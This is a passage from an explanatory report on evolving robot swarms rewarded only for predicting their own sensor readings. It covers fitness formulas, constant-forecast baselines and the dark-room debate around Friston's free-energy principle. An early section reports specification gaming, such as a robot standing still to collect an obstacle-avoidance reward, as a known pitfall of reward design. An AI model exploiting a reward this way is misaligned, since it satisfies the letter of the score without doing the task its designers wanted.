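# Training embodied agents only to predict their own sensors, and when the behaviour designers want does not follow

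## What does it mean to reward an agent only for predicting its sensors?

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated creature whose actions change what its sensors read next. Engineers usually train such an agent by rewarding it for a task, such as covering distance or avoiding collisions. A small line of robotics research instead rewards the agent only for predicting its own next sensor readings, so how it moves is a side effect of predicting well. The most tested version is called "minimize surprise", where surprise means the gap between the predicted and measured sensor values. Hamann (2014) reported the first results in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise*. Kaiser (2022) took the method from simple simulations to real robots in *The Predicting Swarm*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck.

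### A robot with one sensor

One example is a wheeled robot in a walled arena, with one obstacle sensor at the front. The sensor reads 1 when something is close ahead and 0 otherwise. At every time step the robot either drives straight or turns.

The robot runs two small neural networks. The actor, which many papers call the controller, takes in the current sensor reading and the robot's last action and outputs the next action. The predictor takes in the same reading and the actor's new action, and predicts the sensor reading one step later. It needs the action as input because driving on and turning away lead to different readings. The actual reading one step later serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label any data.

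An evolutionary algorithm then searches for good pairs of networks. It starts with a population of random candidates, each a list of numbers that sets the connection strengths in both networks. It runs each candidate in the arena, scores it, and uses this score, called fitness, to select which candidates to keep and copy. It makes small random changes to the copies and repeats the cycle for many generations. In the simple variant used in most of Kaiser's simulations, the new generation replaces every old candidate except the best one.

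Designers normally use the fitness function to specify the behaviour they want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. Under minimize surprise, fitness is prediction accuracy, calculated as one minus the average absolute difference between predicted and actual sensor readings, so a perfect predictor scores 1.

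Most of the experiments use a robot swarm, a group of simple robots that act on local information with no central control. In each of Kaiser's swarms, every robot carries a copy of the same two networks. In such a swarm, the one-sensor robot would detect neighbours as well as walls, so it would have to predict what copies of itself are about to do.

### Why leave the task out?

Swarms are hard to program by hand. The user wants the group to do something, such as gather or spread out, but can only program the individual robots, and the group's behaviour emerges from many local interactions that are hard to predict. This makes it appealing to let an algorithm find the controller, but then the difficulty is in designing the reward.

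Kaiser gives the example of a designer who wants obstacle avoidance and rewards a robot for every time step in which it does not hit an obstacle. The robot will likely stand still, because a stationary robot hits nothing and earns the full reward. Such results are common enough that Lehman and colleagues could gather 90 anecdotes submitted by people who work with evolutionary algorithms and publish 32 of them, with misspecified fitness functions as one of the four main categories. They compare the experience to stories in which a genie grants a wish literally.

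Designers can patch the rule. Kaiser describes work by Heinerman and colleagues, who evolved obstacle avoidance on real Thymio II robots (small, inexpensive educational machines) by rewarding high forward speed, low turning speed and low readings on the proximity sensors. This solves the problem of the parked robot, which earns nothing for speed. But the formula now also reflects the designers' assumption that good avoidance is fast and mostly straight, so a controller that avoided obstacles safely in wide loops would score lower. Kaiser argues more generally that rewarding particular features of an assumed solution confines the search to solutions of that type and leaves more original ones undiscovered.

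Rewarding only the finished task avoids this but creates another difficulty, which roboticists call the bootstrapping problem. The first candidates are random, and on any non-trivial task they will almost certainly all fail. If they all score zero, the algorithm has no basis for keeping one over another, and the search makes no progress.

A task-independent signal is a reward or fitness whose formula mentions no task that the designer wants done. Prediction accuracy is one candidate; others reward novelty or curiosity. According to Kaiser, such a signal should also not depend on what the sensor values mean, and should work for any body with any set of sensors and motors. Prediction accuracy easily meets these requirements. Its formula stays the same whether a sensor measures distance or light. It also takes little computation, and each robot can calculate its own score from its own readings,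 which suits a system with no central controller. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes the signal as an innate motivation, built into the robots in place of an instruction.

Kaiser openly acknowledges a serious drawback of this approach, which is that it may not produce any behaviour the designer wants. It produces a range of behaviours, within one run of the algorithm or across several, and the designer may be able to pick a useful one. This is reasonable for exploring what a swarm can do, but poorly suited to getting a specific task done by a deadline, such as sweeping a warehouse.

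Changing the reward does not get rid of the parked robot either, because sensor readings that never change are very easy to predict. Kaiser and Hamann (2019), in *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise*, had to plan around this when they placed 100 simulated robots on a grid. They explain that with far fewer or far more robots per cell, a robot could score highly by rotating on the spot and predicting that none, or all, of the cells around it would be occupied. They therefore used intermediate densities, and they say that complex behaviour needs a careful choice of actions, sensors and environment. So although the reward formula contains no task, the designers still build some of their preferences into the arena.

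### Two ways to be right

Suppose the robot with one sensor has driven up to a wall and keeps pushing forward. The sensor reads 1 at every step. The predictor has so far been used only on open floor, so it keeps forecasting 0 and is wrong every time.

One remedy is to change the predictor so that it forecasts 1 whenever the last reading was 1 and the robot is driving on. The other is to change the actor so that the robot turns away as soon as the sensor reads 1, until it faces open floor and the old forecast of 0 comes true. Both raise the score, and the fitness formula has no term that favours one over the other. Kaiser notes that a better predictor captures more about the world, while an agent that chooses its sensations carefully can get by with a simpler predictor. A reward for forecasting can affect movement because changing the actor is one way to raise the score.

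The idea goes back to the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the mind works out the probable causes of its sensations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended this theory of perception to action with his free-energy principle. It holds that organisms constantly reduce a quantity that, in the simplest case, is the difference between predicted and observed sensor values. On Friston's account, they can do so by improving their internal model or by acting so that their sensations match it.

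Hamann's 2014 experiments used a rough version of this as a selection rule. The simulated agents moved around a ring. Each had four binary sensors covering its neighbourhood and could either keep its direction of travel or reverse it. Selection acted directly only on the prediction model, and the controller paired with each model was kept or discarded with it. Groups of agents nevertheless clustered, spread out or flocked, and Hamann describes these collective behaviours as arising "almost only as a by-product".

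Hamann and Kaiser both present the link to theories of brain and perception as loose, and it is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. In Friston's theory, an organism revises its model during its lifetime, whereas in the swarms, surprise falls over generations as the algorithm discards some pairs of networks and copies others. Kaiser adds that it is generally difficult to tell whether the actors have adapted to the predictions or the predictors to the behaviour. A flock of simulated agents on a ring is therefore very little evidence about how brains work, and Friston's theory, whether or not it is right, can't be used to predict whether the robots will do anything useful.

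### When prediction serves another goal

Many systems learn to predict their sensors and also do useful things. In most of them, something other than prediction determines what counts as useful, and it is easy to credit that contribution to prediction by mistake.

In one arrangement, prediction is an auxiliary task that runs alongside the main one. In *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, Nolfi and colleagues (1994) simulated agents that were selected to reproduce based on how well they found food. During its lifetime, each agent also learned to predict where the food would appear next, given the food's current position and the agent's planned movement. Offspring inherited only the parent's original network, without the changes made by learning.

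Learning to predict still helped, as average fitness rose more over the generations with it than without it, although peak fitness did not. After the first generations, agents that learned to predict also became better at finding food during their own lives. Later generations predicted no better at birth, but they learned to predict better from the same experience. Practice at prediction can therefore support a skill, even when offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. It could do so here because selection already favoured agents that ate, and an agent that predicted perfectly but ate nothing would have had no fitness.

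The other familiar arrangement is the world model, a network that learns how an environment responds to actions so that a controller can use it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) demonstrated this clearly in *World Models* with a simulated racing car. They collected 10,000 runs of random driving and trained one network to compress the images and another to predict the next compressed image, without giving either network the game's reward. Then they added a controller with only 867 parameters, compared with more than 4.7 million in the other two networks, and evolved it to cover as much track as possible in as little time as possible. With access to the predictor's internal state, the controller averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, enough to count as solving the game. A controller of the same design without that access averaged 632. Prediction made the car drive much better, but the car learned to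 drive around the track at all because the reward shaped the controller.

Ha and Schmidhuber could train the predictor before the controller because there was only one car. Kaiser points out that this doesn't work in a swarm, because what a robot's sensors pick up depends on its neighbours, which run the same controller. A predictor fitted to one controller goes out of date when the controller changes, so minimize surprise has to evolve the two together.

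Current robot world models keep the same division of labour on a much larger scale. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with no information about the arm's task or whether it had succeeded. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled the approach up to 8 billion parameters and 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The model takes in numerical features of camera images, together with the robot's movements, and predicts the features of the next image. Because the recordings already exist, the predictor cannot influence what it has to predict, for example by keeping the arm still to make prediction easier.

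To get the arm to do something, a person supplies a photograph of the finished state. A planner samples many sequences of movements, runs each through the predictor, keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph, and samples new sequences similar to those. Training measures the distance from the predicted features to what the camera recorded next, while planning measures their distance to the goal photograph.

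On a real arm, the largest RoboJEPA model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting an object and 27% at picking an object up and placing it elsewhere. The 2025 model had done better at picking up and placing, with 80% for a cup and 65% for a box, but Assran and colleagues gave it two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. These were extra instructions from people about the task. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the extra photographs helped.

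In RoboJEPA, models that predicted better generally planned better, but this depended on how they were trained to predict. Zholus and colleagues tested planning on a task where simulated arms had to reach around an obstacle. Among models trained on forecasts only two steps long, larger models were not consistently better, and smaller ones often beat them. Training on ten-step forecasts and including some sharper images largely restored the advantage of larger models.

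Without a goal image, the planner has no way to rank its candidate movements, however accurate the forecasts are. Hamann's method uses no goal image and instead ranks actors by how accurate the forecasts are while each one controls the agent.

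## How can rewarding the predictor change what the agent does?

The algorithm is easiest to follow in a grid world where Kaiser ran 100 simulated robots. The grid wraps around at its edges, so it has no walls, and each cell holds at most one robot. At every time step a robot either moves one cell forward or turns 90 degrees to the left or right. A robot that tries to move into an occupied cell stays where it is. Each robot has 14 binary sensors that read 1 for an occupied cell and 0 for an empty one. Together they cover a block three cells wide and five cells long, with the robot in the middle.

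### From sensor readings to a forecast

The actor, a feedforward network, runs first. Signals pass through it once, from input to output. Its 15 inputs are the 14 current sensor readings and the robot's last choice between moving and turning, which is the only information the actor carries over from the past. Eight hidden units combine these inputs, and two outputs set the next action. One output chooses between moving and turning, and the other chooses between left and right.

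The predictor takes the same 14 readings, plus the actor's latest choice between moving and turning. It has 14 hidden units and 14 outputs, each forecasting whether one sensor will read 0 or 1 at the next time step. This network is recurrent, so its hidden units also receive signals from the previous step. A robot that turns away from a neighbour and then back could therefore, in principle, forecast that the neighbour will reappear.

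Kaiser does not give the predictor the direction of the turn, which makes forecasting harder wherever the views to the left and right differ. A predictor that fits its actor well could still partly work out the direction, because the actor chooses it from the same readings. Hamann's original version, in *Evolving Prediction Machines*, gave the predictor even less information. It fed both networks the agent's last action, so the predictor had no direct information about the next one.

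### One generation

The algorithm begins with 50 candidate lists of connection strengths, called genomes, filled with random values between −0.5 and 0.5.

In each trial of a genome, all 100 robots get identical copies of the two networks, start at random positions on the grid and run for 500 time steps. Each genome gets ten trials with different starting positions, and its fitness is the lowest of the ten scores. A genome that scored 0.9 in nine trials and 0.4 in the tenth would average 0.85, but its fitness would be 0.4, below that of a genome that scored 0.7 every time. Kaiser uses the worst trial to eliminate pairs of networks that work only from lucky starting positions. Hamann's earlier version used the average of ten trials, which penalises a single bad trial less.

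The best genome then passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm fills the other 49 places with mutated copies. For each copy, it picks a parent with a probability proportional to the parent's fitness. Each number in the copy then has a probability of 0.1 of being changed by a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4. The run ends after 100 generations and about 50,000 trials.

Selection in this procedure is fairly weak, since a genome with a fitness of 0.80 is only about 14% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.70. The algorithm also never mixes the numbers of two parents, so an actor is always inherited with the predictor from its own lineage, and each has to work with the other as mutation changes them.

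### The score

The fitness formula is the same in all of these experiments, apart from small differences in scaling:

F = (1/TNR) × Σ (1 − |p − s|)

The sum runs over the T time steps in a trial, the N robots and the R sensors each robot has to predict. For each sensor at each time step, s is the actual reading and p is the forecast the predictor made one step earlier. The vertical bars take the absolute difference, so a forecast that is too high counts the same as one that is too low by the same amount. Dividing by TNR turns the sum into an average with a maximum of 1. In the grid world, each trial's average covers 500 × 100 × 14 = 700,000 comparisons.

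Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a long line of robots. The two cells ahead of it and the two behind it are occupied, and the ten cells to its sides are empty. If its predictor outputs four 1s and ten 0s in the right places, all 14 predictions match the sensors and the robot scores 1. If a stray robot then stops beside it, one prediction is wrong and the score drops by 1/14, to about 0.93.

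The same fixed forecast is less accurate for robots near the ends of the line. The last robot at each end has two empty cells that the forecast marks as occupied, and its neighbour has one, so any line of at least four robots has six errors in total. A line of four would score about 0.89 and a line of ten about 0.96. A line that runs all the way around the grid has no ends and scores 1. F is therefore higher for longer lines, even though its formula has no term for length or for lines.

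### How selection reaches the actor

The robot's action does not appear in the formula, but it affects F indirectly. Changing the actor's connection strengths changes when the robot moves or turns, which changes which cells are around it and therefore the sensor readings that the predictor's forecasts are compared with.

Suppose a genome's predictor always forecasts an occupied cell directly ahead, and its actor makes the robot turn away whenever it meets another robot. The forecast for that sensor is usually wrong. A mutation then changes the actor so that the robot keeps trying to drive forward instead. The other robot blocks it, and as long as neither moves, the forecast is right at every step. The genome's fitness rises even though its predictor has not changed, and it is more likely to leave copies, which carry the new actor as well as the predictor.

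The effect is larger in a swarm than this example suggests. Because all 100 robots run the same networks, the mutation that makes one robot stay put when it meets another makes its neighbours do the same. A single change to the actor therefore alters both what each robot does and what it has to predict.

This indirect route is also why the method uses evolution. A designer could train the predictor with ordinary machine learning, because the next sensor reading supplies the correct answer, but the actor has no correct answer to learn from because nobody has specified what the robot should do. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for the actor and predictor together. Kaiser and Hamann contrast this with homeostasis, a method by Der, Martius and Herrmann that uses the prediction error to train the controller and predictor directly and simultaneously.

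Kaiser and Hamann describe the actor as subject to both genetic drift and indirect selective pressure. In genetic drift, changes spread or disappear by chance because they make no difference to survival. The two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different mutations. Selection acts on a mutation of the actor only if it makes the readings easier or harder for the actor's predictor to forecast. Other mutations drift, even if they make the robot much better or worse at something a user cares about.

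Kaiser mentions an extreme case in which only drift can change the actor. If 100 robots share a grid of 100 cells, every cell is full and no robot can move. The perfect predictor always outputs 1 for every sensor. Every actor scores the same with it, so selection cannot favour one over another.

In this full grid, the predictor clearly did all the adapting. The opposite happens when a designer fixes the predictor's outputs in advance, so that only the actor can change. In an ordinary run both networks mutate, and you can't tell from the finished pair which one adapted to the other. When Kaiser and Hamann averaged the forecasts of their evolved robots, the averages closely matched the patterns the robots had formed. Robots in lines forecast neighbours ahead and behind, and robots in clusters forecast neighbours nearly all around. The robots may have lined up first, and mutation may then have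 tuned the predictor to the line. Or an early predictor may have happened to forecast neighbours ahead and behind, which favoured any actor that made this come true. Either history would produce the same match, but someone who had saved the genomes of every generation could get some indication of which occurred by pairing early actors with late predictors and late actors with early predictors.

### What a constant forecast earns

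A predictor can score well without learning anything about how actions change sensor readings. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows how well such a predictor can score.

Suppose a sensor reads 1 with probability q, and the predictor always outputs the same number p, somewhere between 0 and 1. When the sensor reads 1, the comparison scores p. When it reads 0, the comparison scores 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

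qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. If q is above one half, the best choice is p = 1, which scores q; if q is below one half, it is p = 0, which scores 1 − q. The best constant forecast is therefore the more likely value, and it scores max(q, 1 − q). The robot's score is the average of this quantity over its 14 sensors.

An accuracy figure from this kind of experiment means little without knowing how crowded the arena was. If 100 robots are scattered at random on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each robot has 99 others spread over the remaining 399 cells, so the probability q that a given cell is occupied is about 0.25. A robot that spins on the spot and forecasts "empty" for every sensor would score about 0.75. On a grid of 15 by 15, q is about 0.44 and the same strategy would score only 0.56. The best evolved pairs of Kaiser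 and Hamann reached median scores of 0.80 on the larger grid and 0.71 on the smaller one. The lower score is the larger improvement over the spinning robot, at 0.15 compared with 0.05.

The results from Hamann's agents on a ring are consistent with this. The agents predicted most accurately on the most crowded ring and the emptiest one (about 92% and 91%), and least accurately at a medium density (83%). Hamann explains this by noting that sensors change little when neighbours are nearly always present or nearly always absent.

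The formula also shows that when a predictor never changes its forecast, the actor can raise the score by pushing q towards 0 or 1. Robots that keep apart might have an occupied cell in view only 5% of the time, and robots packed into a crowd might have one in view 95% of the time. This part of the score is 0.95 in both cases, although most users would want the robots either to spread out or to gather.

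A good predictor scores at least as well as the best constant forecast, and it can score higher. If a sensor alternates between 0 and 1, q is one half, so every constant forecast scores 0.5, while a predictor that outputs the opposite of the current reading scores 1. In principle, F can therefore reward a robot that patrols a fixed loop as highly as one that stays in place. But for the patrol, mutation has to find both an actor that keeps to the loop and a predictor that tracks it. A predictor that always outputs 0 is much easier to find by chance. Kaiser, Kluth and Hamann (2023), in *Evolving Dynamic Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise*, acknowledge that the method had until then produced only static or repetitive behaviours, which kept the sensor input mostly constant and so easy to predict.

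### Prediction error and surprisal

Hamann's *Evolving Prediction Machines* uses "surprisal" to mean the prediction error. In probability theory, surprisal is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what was observed. It is zero for an event the model considered certain and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

F and surprisal favour different forecasts when the predictor can express doubt. Suppose a sensor reads 1 in 70% of time steps. Under F, a constant forecast of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average and a constant forecast of 1 scores 0.70, so F rewards false certainty. Under surprisal, the best constant forecast is 0.7, which averages about 0.88 bits, while a forecast of 1 gives infinite surprisal the first time the sensor reads 0. The predictor in the grid world can only output 0 or 1, so it cannot express doubt.

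Absolute error and surprisal both allow a perfect score when a sensor never changes. Under both measures, a sensor that reads 1 in 5% of steps is also exactly as easy to forecast as one that reads 1 in 95% of steps. Replacing absolute error with surprisal would therefore give the robots better-calibrated predictors but still not favour gathering over spreading out.

### Why the score cannot pick out useful behaviour

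Fitness F depends only on forecasts and sensor readings, so the robots' behaviour can change it only by changing what the sensors read and how well the predictor can forecast those readings. If two behaviours produce equally predictable readings, and the predictors exploit this equally well, both receive the same fitness, however much they differ otherwise.

Many behaviours produce equally predictable readings. Kaiser and Hamann defined eight patterns that their robots might form, including lines, clusters, pairs and evenly spaced lattices, and they note that a robot can score highly in any of them by always making the same prediction. On the smaller grid, average scores were 0.708 for swarms that formed lines, 0.701 for clusters and 0.695 for a single crowd, although these patterns look clearly different.

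Doing nothing also belongs on this list. Kaiser and Hamann gave their robots no action for stopping, to rule out swarms that stand still from the start. The robots could still hold their positions, either by turning at every step or by driving against a neighbour that blocked the way. Both keep the sensor readings steady when the surroundings are steady, so a robot can run its motor constantly and still be inactive for practical purposes.

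F therefore cannot rank behaviours by usefulness. Suppose a user wants the robots to form a barrier across a corridor. The sensors detect only neighbouring robots, so a line of ten robots across the corridor produces the same readings as a line of ten in an empty corner. Both lines get the same fitness, although only the first is a barrier. Adding a sensor that detects the corridor walls would make the readings differ, but F would then be higher for whichever position was easier to predict, which might still be the corner.

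The weakest step in this argument is the claim about equal predictability, because it depends on the environment. On the larger grid the average scores were further apart, at 0.833 for lines and 0.734 for clusters, so rewarding F would have given some help to a user who wanted lines and worked against one who wanted clusters. In an environment that keeps disturbing a passive robot, standing still would not give steady readings either, and the reward would favour whatever prevents the disturbance. The argument therefore shows that rewarding prediction accuracy favours one behaviour over another only when it is more predictable, which helps the user only if the more predictable behaviour is also the useful one.

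### Neither provoked nor guaranteed

Kaiser, Potten and Hamann (2023), in *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception*, write that under a reward for prediction alone the emergence of desired behaviours is "neither provoked nor guaranteed", because the reward has no term for them. These are separate problems. A behaviour is not provoked if nothing in the reward pushes the search towards it, and not guaranteed if a run may end without it.

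Rewarding a behaviour can encourage it without guaranteeing it. Kaiser, Potten and Hamann wanted swarms to agree on whether black or white tiles covered more of the floor. When they rewarded correct opinions directly, the best candidate in three of ten runs on a difficult floor still failed at least one of its six trials. When they rewarded only prediction accuracy, a swarm lost no fitness by agreeing on the wrong colour.

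The reverse happens when 100 robots fill a grid of 100 cells. Every run ends with the robots packed together, so a user who wants that result is certain to get it, but the reward contributes nothing because the robots have no room to do anything else.

Repeating the search helps with only one of the two problems, the lack of a guarantee. On the larger grid, clusters appeared in 6% of runs. If that is the true rate, a user who carries out 50 runs has about a 95% chance of getting at least one swarm that clusters, so more computing time mostly solves this problem. More runs do not add selection pressure towards the behaviour the designer wants. If a swarm forms a barrier with a gap in it, and closing the gap would not make the readings more predictable, the algorithm will not select for a mutation that closes it, though more runs may still produce a better barrier by chance.

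The designer therefore still has to choose among the behaviours that emerge. Kaiser and Hamann, in *Evolution of Diverse Swarm Behaviors with Minimal Surprise*, describe the method as biased towards "boring behaviors", collective behaviours that are easy to predict, although some of them are useful. They suggest automating the choice with a task-specific fitness function that scores the finished swarms. The designer would then have to specify the task, but the function would only rank the behaviours that prediction had already produced, without improving them.

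## Why would such an agent not simply stay in a dark room?

The robots that hold their positions because still surroundings are easy to predict illustrate a more general objection. If an agent acts only to reduce surprise, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem and have mostly debated it as a challenge to Friston's free-energy principle. The debate matters for robots because the standard reply works only for agents whose expectations resist change.

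### Surprisal and free energy

Under Friston's principle, an organism has a generative model, which assigns a probability p(o, x) to each combination of a sensory observation o and a hidden cause x. In this notation, surprisal is −ln p(o). To calculate it exactly, the organism would have to add up the probabilities of every possible cause, which is usually impractical. It can instead hold an approximate belief Q(x) about the causes and calculate the variational free energy (VFE):

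VFE = E[ln Q(x) − ln p(o, x)] = −ln p(o) + D[Q(x) ‖ p(x | o)]

E is an average over the belief Q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from the correct belief given the observation. D is never negative, so VFE is an upper bound on surprisal. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) explains that an organism that lowers this bound also gets a better estimate of surprisal.

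Suppose a creature's model gives a 4% probability to being in a cave and seeing darkness, 1% to being in a meadow and seeing darkness, and 95% to seeing light. It wakes up in the dark. The surprisal is −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. If the creature thinks the cave and the meadow are equally likely, its VFE is 4.64 bits. Updating to the correct belief, which is 80% for the cave, lowers this to 4.32 bits, the minimum it can reach by revising its beliefs about where it is. To lower it further, the creature has to walk into the light, where the surprisal is 0.07 bits, or change its model so that darkness becomes more probable.

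### The argument

The dark-room problem can be set out like this:

1. An agent acts only to minimise the surprisal of its sensations over time.
2. Sensations that never change have lower surprisal than sensations that vary.
3. A dark, quiet room provides sensations that never change, and the agent can go there and stay.
4. The agent will therefore find such a room and stay in it.
5. Animals do not do this.
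6. Animals therefore do not act only to minimise surprisal.

Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) traces the dark room idea to a 1992 footnote in which Mumford compared perfect prediction to nirvana. Mumford meant this as an observation about the cortex, not as an objection.

The need to eat does not explain why an agent that only tries to predict its sensors would leave a dark room, because hunger is predictable. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes Klein's point that someone lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that their hunger would get worse and worse until they died.

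Premises 5 and 6 create the problem for a theory of animals. A robot designer already has a problem at step 4, because a robot that stays in a corner is useless regardless of how animals behave.

### A dark room can be surprising

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, rejects premise 2. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations s, which measures how much they vary, but the principle concerns H(s | m), their average surprisal under the agent's model m. The creature in the example receives constant darkness, so H(s) is zero, but every moment in the room has a surprisal of 4.32 bits for as long as the creature's model stays the same. Friston says an agent that predicts rich, stimulating surroundings will leave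 as soon as it can. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, and a dark room does not surprise them.

This is a good answer to premise 2, but it leaves open where the model comes from. The information theorist Thornton illustrates the difficulty with imaginary robot cameras at a football ground. They all see a patch of pink and act to minimise surprise, but they start from different assumptions. One works out its probabilities from the image alone, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. Another expects surfaces to have texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

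Friston replies that one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Clark objects that someone must still specify the job on which the cameras are compared and the period over which to average. Friston thinks the free energy principle already supplies the job, which is to keep free energy low over time. That may be a defensible description of staying alive, but it doesn't require a camera to film the match.

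### Fixed and learned expectations

The reply works if the agent cannot easily change what it expects. If the creature can never revise its 95% expectation of light, it will always find darkness surprising and will keep returning to the light. This "prediction" works as a preference, much like a thermostat setting of 20 degrees, which does not drop after a cold week.

Suppose the creature learns by counting. It starts with the equivalent of 95 observations of light and 5 of darkness, and adds each new observation to the total. After 90 steps in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of one half, and the surprisal of darkness has dropped from 4.32 bits to 1. After 1,800 steps, the surprisal of darkness is only 0.07 bits, and the surprisal of light has risen to 4.32.

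If the door is open at the start, an agent that considers only the next step will still walk out, because light is less surprising at that point. An agent that adds up surprisal over a long future may do better to stay. Outside, where 5% of observations are dark, its surprisal would average about 0.29 bits per step indefinitely. In the room, surprisal per step keeps falling towards zero. The two totals are equal after roughly 1,800 steps, at about 520 bits each, so this learner does better to stay if it plans further ahead than that.

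In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent without preferences has the lowest free energy when its model fits its environment. If the agent has preferences, the minimum also depends on which sensations it is set up to seek.

Robots evolved with the minimize surprise method have no such preferences, because evolution can change their predictions in any way that raises accuracy. Friston's reply therefore doesn't apply to them unless the designer supplies a goal by fixing the predictor's outputs in advance. It applies only slightly better to agents trained with SMiRL (Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning), which learn what to expect from the states they have already visited.

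Friston also appeals to evolution, which equips animals with expectations suited to survival. But in Hamann's method, a candidate that forecasts darkness and stays in the dark would score close to the maximum and leave many copies. Friston notes that some researchers treat biological fitness and negative free energy as the same thing. Klein disagrees, because natural selection requires organisms to reproduce as well as survive, and the free-energy principle explains little about reproduction. In the robot experiments, fitness is prediction accuracy, so nothing selects against staying in the dark room.

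### Predictions that act as desires

Sun and Firestone raised a problem with fixed expectations in 2020. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can either drink or drop the prediction. Dropping it may well be easier, so the theory needs to explain why anyone drinks. One answer is that the prediction can't be revised, but people go without water when it is unsafe or when they are fasting, apparently by revising what they expect to do. Adding an exception for every such case turns the prediction into a description of whatever people do.

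The explanation that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave has been compared to B. F. Skinner's behaviourist claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied to Skinner that an explanation which fits every possible behaviour explains nothing, and the same objection applies to the explanation about dark rooms.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue in their reply, *Controlled Optimism*, that organisms need to be optimistic. An animal expects adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and the mismatch with its actual level drives it to look for food. Whether a mismatch leads to action or to a revised belief depends on precision, the confidence attached to each prediction. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while other predictions gain it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker,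 political expectations temporarily have higher precision than signals from the body.

On this view, fixed and learned expectations differ only in degree, which is probably right for people. An expectation also works as a goal to the extent that it resists evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the theory makes testable predictions once an organism's body, niche and initial expectations are specified. A robot's designer would have to specify all three, and the initial expectations would contain the goal.

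In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) respond by imagining a dark room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat. This room would meet every bodily expectation, yet people would still want to leave. They might leave because they also expect friends and hikes, but such predictions count as optimistic only because people want those things.

Their other example is harder to answer. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash to prevent it. If predictions made themselves come true, this person should drink more. The theory could assign low precision to the prediction of drinking and high precision to an expectation of staying sober, but the only apparent reason for doing so is that the person wants to stay sober. The underlying difficulty, as Klein (2020) writes in *Predictive Processing*, is that the theory's toolkit has "no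 desires, no drives, no reward signals".

### A value for information

Another reply is that agents plan ahead and value information. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that leaving the room may increase prediction error now but reduce it later, because the agent learns about the world. Formally, the agent minimises expected free energy, written G. For a plan π, a common version is

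G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here p̃(o) is a distribution over the observations the agent prefers, so the first term is low when a plan is likely to produce those observations. The second term is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects new observations to change its beliefs. Because of the minus sign, informative plans have lower G. An agent that does not know what is outside the room therefore has a reason to open the door.

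Seth and colleagues say that this term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition. Three of the four had already questioned where it comes from in an earlier paper, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which their reply cites. In that paper, Millidge and colleagues extended variational free energy into the future in what they considered the most natural way. Information gain had the opposite sign to the one in expected free energy, so an agent minimising the extended quantity would explore as little as possible. They showed that subtracting information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy, and concluded that the value for information is "present by construction". They did not object to using the term, and they also derived it from a different starting point, in which the agent minimises the gap between the future it predicts and the one it desires.

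The dispute continues. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of defining expected free energy. It finds that one still has no rigorous mathematical justification, while the other has a justification but accounts for only two of the four formulations researchers use.

Even if the mathematics were settled, information gain would draw an agent out of the room only while it had something left to learn. Once it knew its surroundings well, the information-gain term would approach zero and p̃ would determine where it went. An agent whose p̃ favours darkness could explore the whole building and then return to the room. Sun and Firestone add that people replay favourite songs from which they learn almost nothing.

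*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial agent that plans a sequence of actions to reach a desired final state. The goal is a probability distribution over future states, which the derivation takes as given. In the full agent, a higher layer of the model supplies this distribution, but that leaves open where the higher layer gets it.

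The design also returns planning to minimising ordinary variational free energy, by adding two kinds of assumption to the agent's model. Preference priors represent the goal, and epistemic priors favour plans that keep future states open and lead to informative observations. The result holds when the epistemic priors have a particular form, so here too the designer has built curiosity into the model. De Vries and colleagues present the mathematics and leave simulations to later publications.

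### What makes simulated animals stay together?

In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023) simulated animals as groups of 50 agents that stayed together, travelled in one direction or milled around a common centre. According to the abstract, these behaviours emerge "without explicitly building behavioral rules or goals into individual agents". This might seem to show that minimising surprise is enough.

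Each agent senses the average distance to its neighbours in four sectors of its field of view, and how fast each distance is changing. In its model, these distances always drift back towards a fixed value, η (1.0 by default). If the neighbours are further away than η, the agent predicts the distance will shrink. When it doesn't shrink as predicted, the prediction error turns the agent towards them. If they are closer than η, the error turns it away.

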